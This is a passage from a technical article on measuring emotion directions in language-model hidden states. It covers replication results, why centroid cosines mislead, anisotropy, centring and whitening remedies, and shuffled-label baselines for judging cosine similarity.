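Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones with the same prompt, topics and emotion words. Hollowell also followed the original procedure for extracting the vectors wherever it was specified. The main analysis used layer 31 of 46.

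| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on component 1 | about 26% | 26.7% |
| Variance on component 2 | about 15% | 13.4% |
| Component 1 and human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Component 2 and human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 emotions, the correlations are imprecise. Hollowell's 95% intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so the small differences between the models may be due to chance. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, since they came from 300 people about 50 years ago.

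The valence result was consistent across layers and sets of emotions, but the arousal result was not, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The correlation between component 2 and arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26 before it settled at positive values. It was also weaker with fewer emotions, falling to a median of 0.43 when Hollowell recomputed the components for random subsets of 27 emotions.

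Principal components depend on which emotions a researcher includes, and most ordinary emotion corpora have far fewer than 171 labels. The second component of a corpus with six labels may therefore have little to do with the second component found with 171 labels. A contrast vector avoids this problem because it depends only on the centroids of the two emotions it compares.

In Gemma, emotions with similar meanings also have similar vectors. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" is 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees. Hollowell's ten clusters include Hostile Anger, with 17 emotions, and Fear and Overwhelm, with 29. On average, 95% of an anger word's ten nearest neighbours belong to the anger cluster, compared with about 89% for the fear region. Many cluster boundaries shifted when Hollowell reran the clustering algorithm with different random starting points, but these two clusters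 were among the most stable.

The near-synonyms also illustrate what happens when a researcher subtracts similar vectors. For two vectors of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 (1 − cos(a, b))

so a cosine of 0.987 leaves a difference with a length of only 0.16, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. A contrast between "afraid" and "scared" would consist largely of accidents of the stories. Anger and fear are much further apart than that, but the same formula explains why any contrast shrinks as its two emotions become more alike.

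Neither study tested dominance, the scale on which anger and fear differ most in human ratings. Hollowell lists dominance as an open question and suggests component 3, which explains 11.6% of the variance, as a candidate. The first three components together explain only 52% of the variance, and the other 48% could include many differences between anger and fear that no psychological scale describes.

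Component 2 may already include some dominance. In Gemma, "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" lie at the unpleasant end of component 1, while "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" lie at the active end of component 2. Human raters give anger and fear the same arousal, so a pure arousal component should place terror about as high as outrage. Playfulness and outrage also both involve a sense of control. However, the words at a component's extremes are weak evidence, and a proper test would correlate component 2 with dominance ratings.

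### How much comes from vocabulary

Hollowell also measured how much of this structure exists before the model's first layer runs. For each story, Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors that the model looks up for the tokens, then put the averages through the same steps as the hidden states.

| | Fixed token vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
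| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Claude was prompted not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, but the remaining vocabulary was enough to bring "afraid" and "scared" close together. Stories about fear share words for darkness, breath and hiding, for example, regardless of how the model later processes them. An anger-minus-fear contrast will therefore contain differences in word choice, which may not carry over to a corpus with different vocabulary. Most of the correlation for arousal, by contrast, appears only after many layers of processing.

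One result suggests that the vectors capture more than patterns in Claude's fiction. Hollowell applied them to 723 documents from public text collections, chosen because they produced the strongest readings. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell calculated how closely the two readings rose and fell together from token to token. These values correlated at 0.907 with the cosine similarities between the vectors. Some of this agreement follows from the geometry of projection, though, because two vectors that point in similar directions tend to give similar readings on almost any text.

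### Distances between emotions in Reddit comments

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result using human-written text. They prompted Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments. For each comment that a model classified correctly, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens at each layer. Only about 19% of comments qualified for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the analysis favours comments whose emotion was easy for the model to classify.

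The researchers trained a probe to separate each pair of emotions and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them, without computing emotion vectors. The distance was near 0.5 for pairs the probe could hardly tell apart and near 1 for pairs it separated easily.

They then turned these distances into a map with multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. It starts from the matrix

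B = −½ J D² J

where D² contains the squared distances and J subtracts the mean from every row and column. The eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues supply the coordinates. Two of them give a flat map.

Choi and Weber compared this map with human valence and arousal ratings from ANEW, a standard list of rated English words. They rotated and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, measured the fit, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times with shuffled emotion labels. The fit was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. In the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it was better in 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones.

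About 5% of layers would pass such a test by chance, so the alignment is real, at least in Gemma and Mistral's later layers. But it applies to the map as a whole, and the researchers were free to rotate the map, so the result does not show that either axis alone is valence or arousal. They also compared the map with only two scales, and the human ratings of anger and fear are nearly the same on both.

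The full set of distances did not fit into two dimensions. Choi and Weber calculated a participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variation is spread over:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of B. The ratio was about 17 in Gemma, with 20 emotions, and between 9 and 14 in Mistral, with 16 emotions.

Some of that spread probably comes from the way Choi and Weber measured distance. The average accuracy in Gemma was above 0.9 in every layer, and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so most of the distances must have been nearly equal. Twenty points at exactly equal distances need 19 dimensions and vary equally along all of them. A ratio of 17 is close to that limit, and reflects how easily the probes separated the emotions more than how many emotional scales the model has. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also held with cosine distances.

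### What "linear" means for a contrast

Subtracting the fear centroid from the anger centroid gives a direction whenever the two differ, so finding one is not evidence that a model represents the difference linearly. Randomly assigned labels would also give a direction, though the difference vector would be short and would change with each assignment. Evidence has to come from other results, such as the direction correctly separating new anger and fear texts, or another corpus producing the same direction.

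Contrasts are also not independent of one another. The K emotion vectors in a corpus add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and all of them fit into at most K − 1 dimensions. With three emotions, every contrast lies in one plane:

(anger − joy) − (fear − joy) = anger − fear

Six emotions give 15 pairwise contrasts, but these span at most five dimensions. High cosine similarities between two corpora for all 15 contrasts therefore count as far fewer than 15 separate confirmations.

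The midpoint between the anger and joy centroids in the human ratings has a valence of about 0.13 and an arousal of about 0.54. This is almost neutral in pleasantness but highly agitated, whereas neutral text is calm. Hidden states moved in a straight line from joy to anger may therefore never pass through neutral.

Choi and Weber found that the models' emotion maps resemble a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Psychologists have described the same shape in human ratings, where it arises because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing.

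To measure the curvature, Choi and Weber compared multidimensional scaling with Isomap, which measures distance along a chain of neighbouring points instead of straight across. In one dimension, Isomap preserved each emotion's neighbours better, with a median neighbourhood-preservation score 0.161 higher in Gemma and 0.127 higher in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the methods differed by less than 0.03. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean", meaning that straight lines are a good approximation despite some curvature.

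The curvature matters less for anger and fear than for anger and joy. Anger and fear are both negative emotions on the same arm of the V, so the straight line between them does not have to cross the gap between the two arms.

Even a perfectly linear contrast between anger and fear can mislead when applied to other emotions. Projecting the human ratings onto the anger minus fear direction gives 0.14 for anger, −0.55 for fear and 0.48 for joy. Joy scores higher than anger because it has higher valence and dominance. A high score would therefore be evidence of anger only in a text already known to be either angry or fearful.

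### Fear, threat and arousal

A direction extracted from fearful texts may respond to danger even when nobody in the text is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more. The messages differed only in the dose, 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg in another. In late layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose.

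The "terrified" vector responded to a threat that the user had not noticed, and the researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than of the user's feelings. The difference was largest just before the reply began, so it may also reflect preparation for a worried answer.

The fear vectors in Gemma show another kind of overlap. For each of 16 fear words, Hollowell found the 20 passages in the public documents that produced the strongest readings. These 320 passages peaked at only 72 different places, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell describes the group as a "single racing-heart detector" at these extremes. People's hearts also race when they are furious or thrilled, so the strongest readings may partly reflect bodily arousal.

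The highest readings are a poor guide to what a vector represents. For about half of the 171 emotions, the token with the highest reading in the documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the", although the surrounding passage was usually emotional.

Other evidence suggests that the fear vector is more specific than general agitation. Hollowell multiplied each emotion vector by the vectors that Gemma stores for possible next words, to see which words it would make more or less likely. The "afraid" vector would make "panic" and "paranoia" more likely. The words it would suppress most strongly include "exasperated" and "frustrated", which are unpleasant but closer to anger. A vector for unpleasant arousal in general should make those more likely too. Hollowell advises against reading much into individual suppressed words, since many are unrelated to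 any emotion.

Subtracting fear from anger removes the agitation they share, but it does not separate fear from threat. Fearful texts usually describe something dangerous, and angry texts usually describe an offence, so the difference between their centroids could reflect danger and offence rather than the emotions. To separate fear from danger, a researcher would need texts that contain one without the other, such as a cheerful person taking an overdose or a person terrified of a harmless spider.

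Text labeled "fear" can describe a danger, the feeling of fear, or both, and the mix can vary between corpora. A headline about an approaching hurricane may have the label without mentioning anyone who is afraid, while a Reddit comment with the same label may describe the feeling but not its cause. A low cosine similarity between the anger-minus-fear contrasts from headlines and comments could then mean that the headline contrast mostly captures danger and the comment contrast mostly captures the feeling, even if the model represents each of these in the same way in both corpora.

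## Why similar centroids do not show similar contrasts

Some researchers compare two corpora without computing contrasts. They average the hidden states of the angry texts in each corpus, calculate the cosine similarity between these two averages, or centroids, and repeat this for fear and the other emotions. A high cosine doesn't show that the model represents anger the same way in both corpora, because most of a centroid has little to do with emotion. The contrasts can be unrelated even if the centroids are nearly identical, and they can also be identical when the centroids are very different.

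### The parts of a centroid

The centroid for emotion e in corpus A splits into three parts:

μ_(e,A) = s + o_A + t_(e,A)

The shared part, s, is common to all text the model processes. The corpus offset, o_A, is common to all texts in corpus A whatever their emotion, for example because they are all in German or all very short. The emotion part, t_(e,A), is what remains. If s is the average over all corpora and o_A is corpus A's average minus s, the emotion part is the emotion vector. This split requires no assumptions about the model, because the emotion part can be entirely different in each corpus.

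To see what the shared part does to a centroid cosine, combine the other two parts into one remainder for each corpus, r_A and r_B. Suppose s has length S and is perpendicular to both remainders. Then

cos = (S² + r_A · r_B) / √((S² + ‖r_A‖²)(S² + ‖r_B‖²))

and when S is much larger than the remainders,

cos ≈ 1 − ‖r_A − r_B‖² / (2S²)

The centroid cosine therefore approaches 1 as S grows, whatever the remainders are. If both remainders have length 3 and are perpendicular to each other, it is 0.50 for S = 3, 0.92 for S = 10 and 0.99 for S = 30. Even if remainders of that length point in opposite directions, it is 0.98 for S = 30.

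In a contrast within one corpus, the shared part and the offset both cancel:

(s + o_A + t_(anger,A)) − (s + o_A + t_(fear,A)) = t_(anger,A) − t_(fear,A)

### Two worked cases

Corpus A below is the three-entry example used earlier. Corpus B has centroids similar to corpus A's. Corpus C is corpus A with (−8, 0, 9) added to both centroids, a shift that a change of language or genre might cause.

| Corpus | Anger | Fear | Anger minus fear |
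|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 1) | (10, −1, 3) | (0, 3, −2) |
| B | (10, 2, 2) | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 3) |
| C | (2, 2, 10) | (2, −1, 12) | (0, 3, −2) |

The cosines are:

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Anger centroids | 0.995 | 0.32 |
| Fear centroids | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Contrasts | 0 | 1 |

The centroids of A and B agree almost perfectly, but their anger-versus-fear directions are perpendicular. A and C separate anger from fear along the same direction, even though their centroids hardly agree at all.

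Comparing mismatched emotions reveals the problem with A and B. The fear centroid in A has a cosine of 0.95 with the anger centroid in B, which is higher than its cosine of 0.92 with the fear centroid in B. If a_A and f_A are the anger and fear centroids in corpus A, and likewise for B, the dot product of the two contrasts is

(a_A − f_A) · (a_B − f_B) = (a_A · a_B + f_A · f_B) − (a_A · f_B + f_A · a_B)

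For A and B, the dot products of the matching pairs (anger with anger, fear with fear) sum to 106 + 97 = 203, and those of the mismatched pairs sum to 99 + 104 = 203. The dot product of the two contrasts is the difference between these sums, which is 0. A centroid cosine uses only one matching pair, so it cannot show whether anger in one corpus is closer to anger in the other corpus than to fear in the other corpus.

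Models that generate both text and images provide a real counterpart of A and C. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" with 100 pairs of images edited to look happier or sadder. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average happy image was 53 times farther from the average happy sentence than from the average sad image. After a correction for the shared part, the happy centroids from text and images had a cosine of −0.34, but the happy-minus-sad contrasts had a cosine of 0.47, far above chance.

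The centroid cosines also predicted poorly which contrasts would agree. Left versus right had a centroid cosine of −0.44 and a contrast cosine of −0.02, while young versus old had a slightly lower centroid cosine, −0.49, but a contrast cosine of 0.31. Text and images were as far apart in Emu3.5 and Liquid as in UniAR, but the happy-minus-sad contrasts in those two models had cosines of only 0.09 and 0.02. Some image contrasts in Emu3.5 and Liquid changed noticeably between random halves of the data, so noise may explain part of the difference from UniAR.

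### Anisotropy in early models

In many language models, the shared part is large enough to make centroid cosines high for almost any pair of corpora. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be about 0 if hidden states pointed equally in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh called this uneven spread of directions anisotropy and described the hidden states as occupying a narrow cone.

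Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this effect to a few entries of the hidden state. A cosine is a sum over entries, so each entry i makes its own contribution:

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, the first entry accounts for 94% of the cosine between the anger centroids of A and B. In real models, a single entry can account for even more. In two late layers of XLNet, whose hidden states have 768 entries, one entry contributed at least 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the last layer, one entry averaged 180, while the average of all the others was close to 0.

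Timkey and van Schijndel called these dominant entries "rogue dimensions" and found that they also determined which tokens looked similar. When they removed one entry from the vectors in XLNet's last layer, the resulting cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant entries to zero barely changed the next-word predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. The cosine between two centroids in such a layer therefore mostly reflects entries that have little effect on the model's output.

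A contrast cancels the constant part of an entry, however large, but not the part that varies from token to token. The dominant entries responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. Suppose an entry is 300 higher at full stops, which make up 5% of the tokens in angry texts and 4% in fearful ones. Averaging over tokens then adds 3 to that entry of the anger-minus-fear contrast. This is as large as the largest entry in (0, 3, −2), so a small difference in punctuation could dominate the comparison.

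### Measurements on recent models

Recent models vary, but in many of them, unrelated inputs still have high cosine similarity. The figures below come from three studies. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models using sentences in ten languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on computer code, and Zeng and colleagues measured individual text tokens in their three models.

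| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | Holmström and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | at least 0.84 in every layer | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
| CodeLlama | at least 0.74 in every layer | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
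| UniAR | 0.75 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Liquid | 0.51 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 | Zeng and colleagues |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the samples and layers differ, but it shows that a centroid cosine of 0.9 could be unusually high in one model and below the level of random pairs in another. The same caution applies to the centroid cosines that Reichman and colleagues reported between human-written and synthetic corpora.

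The pooling method also affects how high the cosines are. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging over tokens in the same model gave an average cosine of 0.453.

Hidden states can have high cosines with or without a few dominant directions of variation. In Qwen3-8B, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layer Holmström and colleagues examined. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach the same share, although random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine of 0.99 in both models. Variance measures the spread around the average hidden state, while the cosine also depends on how far that average is from zero. A remedy for dominant components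 may therefore do nothing about a large shared average, or vice versa.

### Subtracting a baseline or an average

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs, as Ethayarajh did. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this separately for each model and layer, because unrelated questions had cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Subtraction corrects for the high overall level of the cosines, but the size of the corrected value is hard to interpret. For example, the centroids of corpora A and C have cosines that average only 0.04 higher for matching emotions than for mismatched ones, even though the two corpora have identical contrasts.

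Centring works on the hidden states themselves. A researcher subtracts an average vector before computing any cosines, and the result depends on which average it is. These are the cosines between the anger centroids in the worked cases:

| Average subtracted | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.32 |
| One average for both corpora | 0.74 | −0.86 |
| Each corpus's own average | 0 | 1 |

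Subtracting a single average for both corpora removes what their centroids share but leaves each corpus's offset. The centroids of corpora A and C then lie on opposite sides of the average, which makes their cosine strongly negative. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between their text and image averages, so the cosine of −0.34 between happy text and happy images partly reflects the same effect.

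Subtracting each corpus's own average removes both the shared part and the offset. Adding a constant vector to every hidden state in one corpus then no longer affects the cosine. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that centring changes which transformations leave a cosine unaffected.

With only two emotions, centring each corpus separately gives centroids with the same cosine between corpora as the contrasts, because each centred centroid is half the contrast or its negative. With more emotions, the two cosines can differ sharply. Suppose the first entry is valence, and the centred centroids are (−5, 1) for anger and (−5, −1) for fear in one corpus, but (−5, −1) for anger and (−5, 1) for fear in another. The cosine between corpora is 0.92 for each emotion, because centring removes only what all emotions in a corpus share and leaves the unpleasantness that anger and fear have in common.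 Subtracting fear from anger cancels this equal unpleasantness, so the contrasts are (0, 2) and (0, −2), with a cosine of −1.

Researchers also have to centre each dataset separately before any rescaling. If they scale every hidden state to length 1 and then average, the offset no longer cancels, because it changes the length by which each state is divided. Scaling the centroids in A and C to length 1 before computing the contrasts lowers the cosine between the two contrasts from 1 to 0.88.

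### Removing components and whitening

Another approach, a 2018 method called all-but-the-top, subtracts the average and then removes the leading principal components, about one for every 100 entries in the vector, or about 41 in Llama 3.1 8B. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it by checking whether cosines between words matched human ratings of their similarity. Removing seven components generally improved the match, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The result depended heavily on the number removed, and no number made a significant difference in GPT-2's last layer.

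Removing the leading components may not remove the offset between corpora, because the offset may lie outside them. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In layers where a few components held nearly all the variance, a probe restricted to those components did no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining components was 96–99% accurate. Removing the leading components would therefore leave that difference between languages in place, whereas subtracting one emotion's mean from another's within each language cancels the constant part of the difference.

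The leading components may also contain emotion. In A and C, the direction of greatest variation is close to the offset (−8, 0, 9), which is not perpendicular to the contrast (0, 3, −2), so removing the offset direction changes the contrast to about (−1.0, 3.0, −0.9). The new contrast has a cosine of 0.91 with the original. In a corpus designed to vary mainly in emotion, the first component may be valence, and removing it would discard most of the difference between joy and anger.

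Standardisation keeps every entry but subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, so that no entry dominates merely because it varies more. It was the most consistently successful method in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. Whitening goes further and also removes correlations between entries. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, whitening changes a contrast c into

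c′ = Σ^(−1/2) c

Whitening can change the cosine considerably. If the entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 4, the contrasts in A and B become (0, 3, −1) and (0, 2, 1.5), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.57. The raw cosine treats a unit of every entry equally, while the whitened cosine measures each difference against the usual variation between texts, so neither value is the true one.

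Both corpora need to be whitened with the same covariance matrix Σ. Suppose the variances of the three entries are 1, 1 and 4 in corpus A but 1, 9 and 1 in corpus C. Whitening each corpus separately turns their identical contrasts into (0, 3, −1) and (0, 1, −2), which have a cosine of 0.71. Estimating a covariance matrix for vectors with 4,096 entries also takes several thousand texts, and whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance, where estimation errors matter most.

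### The causal inner product

Standardisation and whitening choose a scale from the texts. Park and colleagues' causal inner product instead takes it from the vectors that the model stores for possible next words. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a change of coordinates, where λ(x) is the last hidden state for text x and γ(y) is the vector for word y:

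ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀ λ(x) and g(y) = A (γ(y) − γ₀)

The next-word probabilities are the same for any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀, so choosing A requires another criterion. In practice, Park and colleagues choose the matrix that whitens the word vectors, making them vary equally in every direction.

Adding a contrast c to the last hidden state changes the score of word y by c · γ(y). The cosine between two contrasts in the new coordinates equals the correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between the score changes they produce. It is 1 if both contrasts raise and lower the scores of the same words in the same proportions. Stretching the hidden states and adjusting the word vectors to compensate does not change this cosine, but it can change an ordinary cosine.

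A high cosine between centroids still does not show that the contrasts are similar, because the centroids include the shared part, which probably raises the scores of common words such as "the" in every corpus. The interpretation also applies only to the last layer, because later layers transform a contrast from the middle of the model before it reaches the word vectors.

### When corpora have different labels

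Centring each corpus separately turns its centroids into emotion vectors, which depend on the other emotions in the corpus. In corpus A, removing joy from the labels changes the vectors for anger and fear, even though the angry and fearful texts stay the same. The cosine between the vectors with and without joy is 0.83 for anger and 0.55 for fear.

An emotion vector can even be zero, which leaves no direction to compare. If the third label is rage, with a centroid of (10, 5, −1), instead of joy, the average over the three emotions is (10, 2, 1). This is also the anger centroid, so the emotion vector for anger is zero. The anger-minus-fear contrast is (0, 3, −2) in all these cases.

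Label frequencies have a similar effect if a researcher averages all texts instead of the emotion centroids. A corpus with ten times as many joyful texts as fearful ones has an average close to the joy centroid. Researchers can avoid both problems by averaging only the centroids of emotions that both corpora label, or by comparing contrasts.

A contrast depends partly on the label list, because the list affects which texts receive each label. GoEmotions has separate labels for annoyance and nervousness. In a corpus with only six emotions, an annotator would probably label an annoyed comment as anger and a nervous one as fear. The anger and fear centroids in that corpus would then include milder emotions, and the contrast between them could change in direction as well as length.

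### Topics, phrases and lengths that go with an emotion

In the earlier example with politics, the topic stayed in the contrast because it was more common in angry texts than in fearful ones. In general, if feature k adds a vector g_k to a text's hidden state and p is the share of texts with that feature, the contrast is

emotion difference + Σ_k (p_(k,anger) − p_(k,fear)) g_k

If the angry texts are mostly about politics and the fearful ones mostly about illness, both topics remain in the contrast.

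Such imbalances can make two corpora look more alike than they are. The contrasts (0, 3, −2) from A and (0, 2, 3) from B are perpendicular. If the angry texts in both corpora tend to be about politics, and this adds 4 to the first entry of each contrast, their cosine becomes 0.55. The two directions would then look moderately similar, but all of the similarity would come from politics.

Topic imbalances can also hide a real agreement between contrasts. Suppose the emotion difference is (0, 3, −2) in two corpora, but political texts are mostly angry in one and mostly fearful in the other. If this imbalance adds 4 to the first coordinate in one corpus and subtracts 4 in the other, the measured contrasts are (4, 3, −2) and (−4, 3, −2), and their cosine is −0.10.

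Phrases can have the same effect as topics. "I'm afraid" often introduces a polite refusal, and if annotators label such comments as fear, politeness becomes part of the fear centroid. Length is easier to measure. In the code models, the more two programming languages differed in length, the lower their centroid cosine tended to be, with correlations of magnitude 0.24 to 0.49. Length cancels as part of the offset if all headlines are short, but it remains in the contrast if angry comments are longer than fearful ones.

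One remedy is to compute the contrast separately within each topic and then average the results with equal weights:

(1/K) Σ_k (μ_(anger,k) − μ_(fear,k))

Here K is the number of topics. The calculation requires topic labels and enough angry and fearful texts about each topic. A simpler check is to subtract the average hidden state for neutral texts about illness from the average for neutral texts about politics, then compute the cosine between this topic direction and the anger-minus-fear contrast. A high cosine would suggest that the contrast includes topic but would not prove it, because a neutral description of cancer may itself move the hidden state towards fear.

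## How high a cosine has to be

To interpret the cosine between two emotion contrasts, a researcher needs to compare it with the cosines for unrelated directions, other pairs of emotions and repeated samples. Suppose the anger-minus-fear contrasts from two corpora have a cosine of 0.4, and neither topic nor length explains it. Although the angle between them is a wide 66 degrees, 0.4 is far higher than expected for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. It could also be the highest cosine that two samples from the same corpus would reach if each held only a few dozen texts.

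### Random directions

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two directions chosen at random. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other, scaled to length 1. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

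Zeng and colleagues used this baseline for their text and image contrasts, with a threshold of two standard deviations. The happy-minus-sad cosine of 0.47 in UniAR is 30 standard deviations above zero. Two directions can easily pass this threshold and still have very little in common. The cosine of 0.09 in Emu3.5 is six standard deviations above zero, but the two directions are 85 degrees apart.

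The baseline is also too lenient, because hidden states don't vary equally in all directions. If most of their variation lies in a few dimensions, two contrasts that consist purely of noise will both lie mostly in those dimensions, and their cosine can be far from zero by accident. A fairer baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as the hidden states, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does in a study of how models explain their answers. For two such directions, with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

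√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ) = 1/√PR

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions that Choi and Weber computed for their emotion maps. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives its limits: 1 if all variation lies along one direction, and d if it is equal in every direction. With 4,096 entries but a participation ratio of 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, nine times the value for random directions. A cosine of 0.25 would then be unremarkable.

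Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They used 128 pairs of texts to compute a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They then took its cosine with three kinds of random directions, 320 of each kind.

| Random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of cosines of at least 0.5 |
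|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| From the same pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The value of 0.34 is close to 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, the value for a direction lying entirely within those eight dimensions. Nearly all of the real direction therefore lay in the few dimensions where hidden states vary most, and high cosines are common there.

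### Shuffled labels

A researcher can also measure the baseline with the corpora themselves. The method is to keep all texts and their hidden states, reassign the anger and fear labels at random within each corpus, recompute both contrasts and take their cosine. A thousand repetitions give the range of cosines that these hidden states and sample sizes produce when the labels carry no information. The shuffled contrasts inherit the uneven spread of the hidden states, so it needs no separate correction. With B shuffles, the p-value is

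p = (1 + number of shuffled cosines at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

*ParaGeo* (2026) applies this method to directions in speech, using 80 labels that describe a speaker's delivery rather than the words. The mean cosine was 0.285 with the real labels. Over 1,000 shuffles of the labels, it averaged 0.017, with a 95th percentile of 0.031. No shuffle reached 0.285, so p was 1/1,001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles.

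*ParaGeo* shuffled the labels separately within each sentence, because using the same shuffle everywhere would only have renamed them. A researcher comparing two corpora likewise has to shuffle each one independently, because swapping "anger" and "fear" in both would reverse both contrasts and leave their cosine unchanged.

The shuffled values can also serve as a new zero point. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rescales similarity scores so that those below a high percentile of the shuffled scores become 0, while perfect similarity stays at 1. If the score at that percentile is 0.2, a linear rescaling of this kind turns a cosine of 0.4 into 0.25.

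Shuffling the anger and fear labels across a whole corpus breaks their link to topic as well as to emotion. The cosine between two contrasts would then exceed the shuffled baseline even if they agreed only because angry texts are mostly political in both corpora. Shuffling within each topic avoids this because every topic keeps its share of anger and fear labels, so the shuffled contrasts have the same topic imbalance as the real ones.

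*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), an early study of word vectors, used a similarly restricted shuffle. It compared the differences between the vectors of matching words, such as a country and its capital, with the differences after shuffling the capitals. Each shuffled difference was still between a country and a capital, so the comparison isolated the effect of pairing them correctly.

When texts are related, the range of cosines from shuffled labels can be too narrow. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes this problem in brain recordings, where shuffling individual time points destroys the signal's smoothness and makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. A corpus with 20 comments from each discussion thread could have a similar problem. If the comments in a thread mostly share a label, the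 researcher should reassign labels to whole threads.

Shuffling can also make the range too wide, as the last row of the table from Luo and colleagues illustrates. Swapping labels at random in 128 pairs rarely leaves exactly 64 of them the right way round. The surplus on one side leaves some of the original direction, or its opposite, in the shuffled one. More pairs don't solve this, because the leftover direction and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

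A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the difference within pair i, u is the original direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the square root of the average square. The formula predicted 0.61 for their direction, and the measured value was 0.58.

If two emotions are very well separated, many shuffled contrasts will have high cosines with each other, so a real agreement may not stand out. Comparing dot products as well as cosines helps, because shuffled contrasts are usually much shorter than real ones and only the dot product depends on length.

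### Contrasts that share an emotion

If the cosine between the anger-minus-fear directions from two corpora exceeds the shuffled baseline, the directions have something in common, but it may be broader than the difference between anger and fear. The anger-minus-fear direction from one corpus should therefore also have a higher cosine with the other corpus's anger-minus-fear direction than with its anger-minus-sadness direction.

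Some similarity to anger minus sadness is unavoidable. If a, f and s are the centroids for anger, fear and sadness, then

(a − f) · (a − s) = ½ (‖a − f‖² + ‖a − s‖² − ‖f − s‖²)

If all three distances equal D, the dot product is D²/2, and dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of 0.5. The centroids form an equilateral triangle, and the two contrasts are sides that meet at 60 degrees. When all emotions are equally far apart, anger minus fear has these cosines with other contrasts:

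| Other contrast | Cosine with anger minus fear |
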